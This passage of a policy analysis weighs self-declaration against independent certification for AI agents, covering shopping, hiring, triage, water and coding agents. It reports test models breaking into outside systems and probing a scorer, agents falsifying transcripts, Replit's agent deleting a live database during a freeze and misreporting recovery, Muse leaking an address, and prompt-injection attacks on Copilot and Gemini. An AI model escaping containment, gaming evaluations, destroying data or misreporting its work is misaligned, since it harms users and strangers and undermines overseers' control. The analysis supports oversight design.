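Monitoring uses real purchases, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. It also collects evidence quickly, since the agent makes 3,000 purchases in about seven hours. But it tests the agent on customers, who can be harmed by its faults. A vendor can limit the harm by giving a new version to 5% of customers first. Those customers would make 3,000 purchases in six days, and the 1% fault would cause about 30 unconfirmed charges. Releasing the same version to everyone would cause about 600 in that time.

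For the shopping agent, combining vendor monitoring with independent checks is probably the best value. The vendor runs automated tests on every version, releases it gradually and compares payments with confirmations every day. A certifier retests on dates the vendor can't predict and reads the change records once a year. The agent then needs a full reassessment only when its model, tools or permissions change. Monitoring works here because an unconfirmed charge shows up in a payment log. It would be much weaker for the CV-screening agent, whose mistakes leave no such trace.

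### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The developers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure how well the models could hack. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents on sale misbehave, but much better evidence of how long a company can overlook what its own models have done.

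OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it.

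The first account left out a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traced the unauthorised activity back to May, when an internal team noticed some of it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that staff investigated an alert on 27 June and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The monitoring worked, but staff didn't understand how serious the alert was.

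Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

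Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

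Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the outside testing company Irregular had misconfigured a test, which gave the model internet access. Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report. Reuters gives no date for the attack, so its article doesn't show how long the attack took to discover.

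### What a declaration or an audit would have revealed

If each company had been asked in June 2026 to declare that its hacking tests were cut off from the internet, managers at Anthropic and Meta would probably have signed in good faith, but their statements would have been false. The declaration would have helped only if the companies had to search their records before signing. When Anthropic did search, it found three incidents in about a day, so the requirement would have added little work. At OpenAI, a manager who asked every team before signing might have heard about the activity in May.

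An outside auditor who read only the test plans would have wrongly concluded that the tests had no internet access. Trying to open a web page from inside one of the misconfigured tests could have revealed the fault in minutes. That check might have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the models got out through previously unknown flaws in other software. To catch that problem, the auditor would have needed to see the June alert and ask why the test continued.

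Outside testers can also cause the problem. Irregular provided the environments where the incidents at Anthropic and Meta happened, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case in one of Irregular's tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute responded much faster in a separate case, according to the same announcement. It was watching for unusual data transfers during a test, noticed unauthorised activity three days after the test started, and contained it within about an hour.

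Outsiders were most useful in explaining the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had first said that its models were trying to steal test answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the models already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

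OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. The three investigators spent six days on its premises, could examine only certain dates and had to let the company remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the activity in May and OpenAI's own response. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

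Anthropic offered METR broader terms, including records from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by October, METR's researchers had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. Wider access should make it harder for a company to steer an investigation away from embarrassing periods, but it also brings back the risk that investigators become too friendly with staff.

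### Logs, reports and complaints

Self-declaration and independent certification both depend on records being kept until someone needs them. The AI Act requires vendors and deployers of high-risk agents to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting the logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence. Two years seems a better minimum for agents that can do serious damage, with stricter access rules where the logs contain personal data.

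The agent must not be able to edit its own logs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. A separate system, such as the payment service, should therefore keep its own record of what the agent did.

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk agent must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these periods start only when the vendor becomes aware of the incident, a vendor can avoid the deadlines by not checking its logs. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty.

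Incident reporting also needs a severity threshold. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most of them with no known harm. An authority that received a full report on each would soon stop reading them. Vendors could instead send monthly counts of minor episodes and full reports on serious ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public information about incidents usually omits the agent's reasoning and browsing history. The full reports should therefore include both, in confidence.

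METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This is a good idea because a company's first explanation can be honest and still wrong, as Anthropic's was.

Outsiders often notice problems that a vendor has missed, so they need somewhere to report them. Meta launched a consumer agent called Muse in September. The Associated Press's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026) describes it as running on a "dedicated, secure virtual machine", a computer simulated in software. Less than three weeks later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's machine. The researcher reported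 it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards such reports.

Most people harmed by an agent, such as a shopper with a strange charge or an applicant rejected for no clear reason, are not security researchers. They need a simple complaint form and a reply from a person. The certifier should receive copies of these complaints, because a vendor can easily dismiss many similar ones as user error.

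### Suspending a certificate and telling deployers

If a notified body finds that a high-risk agent no longer meets the AI Act's requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the vendor corrects the problem by a deadline. A voluntary certifier has this power only if its contract or scheme grants it. The contract should also let the certifier suspend a certificate before hearing the vendor's appeal if people are in danger.

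A certifier may hesitate to suspend a paying client's certificate, and TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a seal. Having the vendor pay the full year's fee in advance would make the certifier less reluctant, and a public register of suspensions would let buyers see whether it ever suspends anyone. The register has to show the current status of each version, since a PDF certificate on the vendor's website will look valid long after it is suspended.

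No certifier can suspend a self-declaration, and authorities check few products. A large customer can partly make up for this by reserving the right to switch the agent off and stop paying if the vendor's claim lapses.

Deployers can only act on a lapsed claim if they know about it. The AI Act requires vendors to tell deployers when they correct, disable or withdraw a high-risk agent that doesn't comply. For any agent, a useful notice would identify the affected versions, explain what could go wrong and tell the deployer what to switch off. The agent's vendor needs the same notice from its model supplier, ideally weeks before the supplier replaces a model.

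### When a security fix can't wait

Vendors object that reassessment could leave customers exposed to attacks while a certifier works through its queue. Urgent flaws are common. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports one that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. A company can postpone a launch if a fix isn't ready, but that doesn't protect people who already use the agent.

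It is usually right to release the fix for a serious flaw before the certifier reassesses the agent. Suppose fraudsters are using the flaw to steal from 20 of the shopping agent's customers a day, and reassessment takes ten days. Waiting would allow 200 thefts. If the fix has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that causes 100 unconfirmed charges a day, releasing it immediately would cause an average of 50 unconfirmed charges over those ten days, and the vendor can refund them.

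The certificate could stay provisionally valid for 14 days after an emergency fix if the vendor runs its automated tests before release and tells the certifier the same day. Similarly, according to the introduction to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an update that reduces the security risk without changing the product's purpose is not normally a substantial modification. The AI Act does not state this as clearly, so vendors of high-risk agents should include security fixes in their plans for future changes.

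Sometimes the vendor can avoid the problem by switching off a feature. In October, Meta suspended Muse's chat-sharing feature after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Removing a feature rarely needs as much testing as repairing it, but customers may depend on it. For example, a hospital can't simply switch off its triage agent on a busy night unless nurses are ready to take over.

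An emergency exception also gives vendors a reason to call every update a security fix. The certifier can discourage this by checking a random sample of emergency releases for other changes. A vendor that hides a new payment tool in a security fix should lose the exception and wait for approval.

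## Six agents and the route each calls for

The six questions about harm, detection and testing lead to a different route for each example agent. Four of the six agents need more outside checking than EU law requires. The euro figures below are illustrative.

### The meeting scheduler

The most important claim about the scheduler is that it never passes on what it reads in its user's inbox. A leak could harm anyone who has ever written to the user, and they might never find out. A double booking is annoying, but the people involved notice it within days and can fix it with an apology.

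Similar assistants have had this weakness. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Other researchers hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to delete appointments and open the shutters in a connected home. Microsoft and Google have since fixed these flaws.

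Limiting the agent's permissions is a better remedy than a certificate. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft European cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. A scheduling agent has to send something, but ordinary software can restrict it to invitations with a date, a time and a meeting link, addressed to people already in the conversation.

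With that limit in place, the vendor's declaration is enough. A customer's IT staff can test the limit in an afternoon, and even a small vendor could pay for the harm the agent could still cause. If the agent can write freely to anyone, especially at a law firm or a hospital, it should have an independent security test, as the shopping agent should.

### The shopping agent

The key claim is still that the agent makes no unconfirmed charges. Such a charge usually harms the customer, who can see it on a bank statement and get the money back. Full certification is poor value for harm of this kind.

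Suppose a faulty version makes unconfirmed charges averaging €60 in 1% of its 10,000 daily purchases, and complaints expose the fault after 30 days. The total loss is €180,000. If, as in the earlier cost test, 10% of agents are unsafe and the certifier catches 60% of them, certification prevents an expected loss of €10,800 but costs €245,000, including delay and the risk of refusing a safe agent.

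| Input | Value used | Value at which certification breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases per day | 10,000 | About 227,000 |
| Average unconfirmed charge | €60 | About €1,360 |
| Time until someone notices | 30 days | About 680 days |
| Chance that the agent is unsafe | 10% | None, even at 100% |
| Share of unsafe agents caught | 60% | None, even at 100% |

The first row assumes that wrongly refusing a safe agent still costs €1 million. If that cost grew in proportion to the number of purchases, no volume would be high enough. The result is therefore fairly robust for an agent with a low spending limit, but much less so for one that can book a €3,000 holiday.

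A narrower test of whether fraudsters can get around the payment safeguards is much better value. Suppose one agent in ten has a serious flaw, and a security firm charges €40,000 for a test that finds 60% of these flaws and causes no delay. If a fraudulent web page could take €200 from each of 5,000 customers before the vendor blocked it, the test would prevent an expected loss of €60,000. It would break even at about 3,300 victims.

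Outsiders should run this test, because an agent that behaves well among its developers may do badly among strangers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly because it gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A shopping agent buys rather than sells, but it will also meet people who want to cheat it.

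The test should cover the customer's personal details as well as their money. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* retells an account by the technology reviewer Matt Robb, who let Meta's agent Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling. Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer Robb's home address and falsely said that Robb was home. Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but by his account it shared the address again when friends tested it. An instruction to the agent is therefore a poor substitute for software that withholds the address until the user approves.

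The vendor should also guarantee refunds, since customers can't count on their bank for one. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". The guarantee should therefore put the burden of proof on the vendor, so that the customer gets the money back within five working days if the payment service has no record of a confirmation. To make that promise credible, a start-up would need insurance, perhaps €1 million to cover the fraud in the example.

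EU law doesn't require the security test or this guarantee. The verdict would change if the agent could raise its own spending limit or make irreversible payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers. The payment safeguards should then have a certificate before release.

### The CV-screening agent

The most important claim is that the agent doesn't rank applicants lower because of their sex, race, age or disability. Rejected applicants can't see when this happens, which is a good reason for an outside audit, although EU law lets the vendor assess itself.

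New York City has required outside audits since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under the four-fifths rule of thumb. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

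Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Two companies can use the same model and have different duties, depending on how much weight they say they give its score.

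Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 known auditors. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all audits reported good ratios, because an audit contains many ratios and can have one bad result among dozens of good ones.

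A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, but the auditor has no information about another 50 applicants. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6. If all of them were women who advanced, it would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, under an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

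At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company may rely on an audit that includes none of its applicants. Some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and many reports gave no version number for the tool.

Auditors of tools that score applicants compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for a firm that sells audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares (the impact ratio) is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the recruiter interviews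 only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

### Who enforced the New York law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its then-commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it hadn't received many complaints.

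The state comptroller's audit that December suggests one reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, even though relying on complaints makes little sense when the victims can't see the harm.

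Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. Employers still have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

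### A bias audit worth paying for

New York's experience is a strong argument against copying its law but a weaker one against outside audits, because many of the auditors did what the rules required and the requirements were too limited. The rules don't cover age or disability, for instance, so an agent that marked down everyone over 50 could get a clean report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

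A useful audit of the CV-screening agent would combine two tests. In the first, the auditor submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a graduation year and compares their rankings, so applicants don't have to reveal anything about themselves. Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington ran this kind of test on three language models in 2024, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. In the second, the auditor examines the results for the employer's own applicants, using the recruiter's actual cut-off. This can reveal indirect bias that swapping names would miss, such as a penalty for career breaks that mostly affects women.

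The auditor should publish the agent's version, the number of applicants with missing data and the range of possible ratios. A public register should keep every report, including old ones. The employer also needs a limit agreed in advance, beyond which it stops using the agent until the vendor fixes it.

An outside audit is therefore the right route if it meets these terms. The vendor's ability to pay matters less here than for the other agents, because most victims will never file a claim. The recommendation would change if the agent stopped ranking applicants and only copied their details into a form. A promise that recruiters "consider every application" shouldn't change it unless the logs show that they regularly open the low-ranked ones.

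### The medical triage agent

The vendor needs to claim both that the agent rarely tells patients who need emergency care to wait and that it rarely sends other patients to the emergency department. The first claim alone is not enough, because it would also be true of a useless agent that sent everyone there.

A wrong answer can kill a patient, and the hospital and the family may not realize the agent caused the death. A few such cases could bankrupt a small vendor. A self-declaration is therefore not enough, and EU law rightly requires a notified body to assess the agent under the medical device rules.

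Earlier medical software shows why the assessor has to look beyond the vendor's figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues tested it independently on about 27,700 patients at a Michigan hospital, it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). It performed clearly worse than Epic's own information suggested. It also raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, so staff had to deal with many false alarms.

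Written cases can partly test triage. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 online symptom checkers on 45 written cases and found that they gave appropriate advice in 80% of the emergencies. Today's agents are probably much better, but written cases are still easier to assess than frightened patients who leave out the crucial symptom.

The hospital should therefore run a certified agent in shadow mode before relying on it. The agent assesses real patients, but nurses make every decision without seeing its advice. Doctors later use the medical records to judge who needed emergency care. If 400 patients arrive each day and 5% are emergencies, the agent assesses 20 emergencies a day. It would take 30 days to reach 598 emergencies, and the agent would have to identify all of them correctly to support a miss rate below 1 in 200.

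A lighter assessment could be enough if a nurse reviewed every recommendation before the patient heard it. But nurses who see 200 good recommendations in a row may stop looking closely. The hospital can measure this by occasionally inserting wrong recommendations and counting how many the nurses catch, with a second nurse ready to stop any they miss. If the nurses catch few, their review isn't a safeguard. If no available assessor can test the agent on patients like the hospital's own, the hospital shouldn't use the agent.

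### The water-utility agent

The most important claim is that the agent can't push chlorine or other chemicals outside safe limits. Residents bear the harm and can't choose another supplier. They may taste too much chlorine, but they may not learn that there is too little until people fall ill.

The cost test at first favours certifying the whole agent. Suppose a serious dosing failure would cost €50 million, 10% of such agents could cause one, and the certifier catches 30% of those. Certification costs €500,000, including delay, and the certifier wrongly refuses 10% of safe agents, each worth €1 million. Certification prevents an expected loss of €1.5 million at an expected cost of €590,000. The result reverses if the loss is below about €20 million, the certifier catches fewer than 12% of unsafe agents, or fewer than 4% of agents are unsafe.

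Physical limits can change the result. Suppose the utility installs a pump that can't exceed the safe dose and a separate chlorine sensor that shuts off the supply if the level is too high or too low. If these reduce the worst loss to €5 million, certifying the agent prevents an expected loss of only €150,000 and is no longer worth it.

The limits then need a certificate. Suppose one set of limits in ten is faulty and an inspector who charges €60,000 finds 80% of the faults. Faulty limits cause a loss only if the agent is also unsafe, and the chance of both is 1% if the faults are independent. The inspection therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × €45 million, or €360,000. It would still pay for itself if only 2% of limits were faulty. Engineers have tested pumps, alarms and shut-off valves for decades, so valid tests and competent inspectors exist for the limits, but not for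 the agent's judgement.

Two incidents that didn't involve AI show how such limits would help. In 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. A limit on the pump would work whether a hacker, an employee or an AI agent changed the setting.

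In Walkerton, Canada, seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill in 2000 after bacteria got into the water. Operators had been recording false chlorine readings, and the public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors would have prevented the outbreak. For the same reason, the agent's own log shouldn't be the only record of the chlorine level.

Certification before use is therefore the right starting position, but the certificate should cover the limits and their installation at that waterworks. The vendor can declare the rest, such as how much electricity the agent saves. EU law lets the vendor assess everything itself, so the utility has to require the inspection in its contract. If a plant can't install such limits, the agent should only advise a human operator until a certifier can show that it reliably finds dangerous faults.

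### The coding agent

A coding agent can harm its user by deleting data, or strangers by attacking their systems. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. The agent told the customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

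The customer noticed that failure immediately, but other failures can stay hidden for months, such as a security hole in the code the agent writes or an intrusion like those Anthropic discovered in its old test records. A large intrusion could also do more damage than a small vendor could pay for.

No valid test can establish that a frontier model will never attack another system, but it is much easier to test whether a particular deployment would stop such an attack. An assessor can try to reach outside addresses from the agent's workspace, look for passwords the agent could use, and check whether the agent can change live data without approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that software outside the model should enforce such limits on permissions. They also report that the draft European cybersecurity standard specifically lists open-ended code execution as a risk.

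The right route is an outside audit of the model's developer and an assessment of each kind of deployment. The audit covers what the customer can't check, such as how the developer investigates alerts and protects the model from theft. The assessment covers the tools, passwords and network access that the vendor and customer add. A customer's security staff can assess the risk to its own data, but an outsider should assess any deployment with open network access, because strangers bear that risk. A five-person company could instead buy a standard workspace that an independent firm has already tested.

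EU law requires no conformity assessment of the agent if the vendor excludes high-risk uses, and the Illinois audits of large developers don't begin until 2028. The vendor's declaration and a quick check by the customer would be enough if the agent had no network access, passwords or live data, and if a person reviewed its code before anyone ran it elsewhere.

### Three mixed routes

Some of these verdicts already combine declaration and certification. Regulators and groups of buyers could use three such combinations more widely.

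**Declaration with random outside checks** suits shopping agents. Suppose 200 vendors declare their agents safe and a public body tests a random 20% each year. At €40,000 per test, this costs €1.6 million a year, or €8,000 per vendor. If a test detects a false declaration 60% of the time, a dishonest vendor has a 12% chance of getting caught each year. The penalty would then have to exceed €2.5 million to outweigh a gain of €300,000 from a false declaration. A start-up couldn't pay that much, so the body also needs the power to stop sales, as well as staff with the expertise that New York's department lacked.

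**Certification of selected claims** suits the water agent and any other agent with a safeguard that ordinary engineers can test. Some American proposals that CDT describes would let outside assessors certify models against specific claims. The vendor should print the certified claim next to the certifier's logo and list its self-declared claims in the same type size, so that buyers don't mistake a narrow certificate for a general one.

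**Declaration now and certification later** suits agents that could do moderate harm and whose tests are still immature. The switch to certification needs a fixed date, because standards can take much longer than planned. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the European drafters were aiming to finish by the end of 2026 but had received over 400 requests to reconsider the risk-management standard alone. If no standard exists by the fixed date, a certifier can test the vendor's published claim instead.

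Even a standard finished on time could measure the wrong things. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly. It would be worth testing a draft standard on agents with known faults before making certification compulsory. This route is unsuitable for the triage agent, since patients shouldn't bear the risk while committees finish their work.

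### When to prefer more declaration or more certification

The case for relying more on self-declaration is strongest when an agent changes quickly and its users can see its failures. A vendor that releases monthly can't wait two months for a certifier. A €200,000 fee may be trivial to a large company but could keep a four-person start-up out of the market, leaving buyers with fewer and perhaps worse agents. Compulsory tests can also be worthless when nobody knows how to run them, as with the random numbers in New York. These arguments apply to the scheduler, the shopping agent and a coding agent in a closed workspace.

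The argument for more certification is that victims can't see the harm and authorities rarely find false declarations. This applies to agents used in CV screening, triage and water treatment, and to coding agents with open network access.

Poor enforcement is a weaker argument for certification than it seems, though. CLASP recommends certification where authorities have few resources, but New York made outside audits compulsory and most of the employers that researchers examined still published none. Certification works only if someone refuses uncertified agents. Hospitals and water suppliers can do this when they buy, but job applicants can't. An audit requirement for CV screening therefore needs a regulator that actively looks for missing reports.

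### Decision table

| Agent | Claim that matters most | Who suffers, and would they notice? | Is there a valid test? | Best route | EU conformity assessment | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduler | It doesn't leak its user's email | The user and their contacts, who may not notice | Yes, for limits on what it can send | Declaration, with restricted permissions | None | It can write freely to anyone |
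| Shopping agent | It makes no unconfirmed charges | The customer, who sees the charge | Yes, for payment safeguards; partly for new frauds | Declaration, independent security test and insured refund guarantee | None | It can raise its spending limit or make irreversible payments |
| CV-screening agent | It doesn't discriminate | Applicants, who rarely notice | Partly: paired CVs and real hiring results | Outside bias audit with a limit set in advance | Internal control | It only copies details and ranks nobody |
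| Medical triage agent | It rarely misses emergencies or raises false alarms | Patients, who may not notice in time | Partly: written cases, then shadow mode | Certification before use, then a local trial | Notified body | Nurses review all its advice and demonstrably catch errors |
| Water-utility agent | It can't push chemicals outside safe limits | Residents, who may notice only when ill | Yes, for physical limits; not for rare errors of judgement | Certification of the limits before use, declaration for the rest | Internal control | It only advises an operator |
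| Coding agent | It can't damage live data or attack other systems | The customer, who often notices, and strangers, who may not | Yes, for the deployment; not for the model | Developer audit and deployment assessment | None, if the vendor excludes high-risk uses | It has no network access, passwords or live data, and a person reviews its code |
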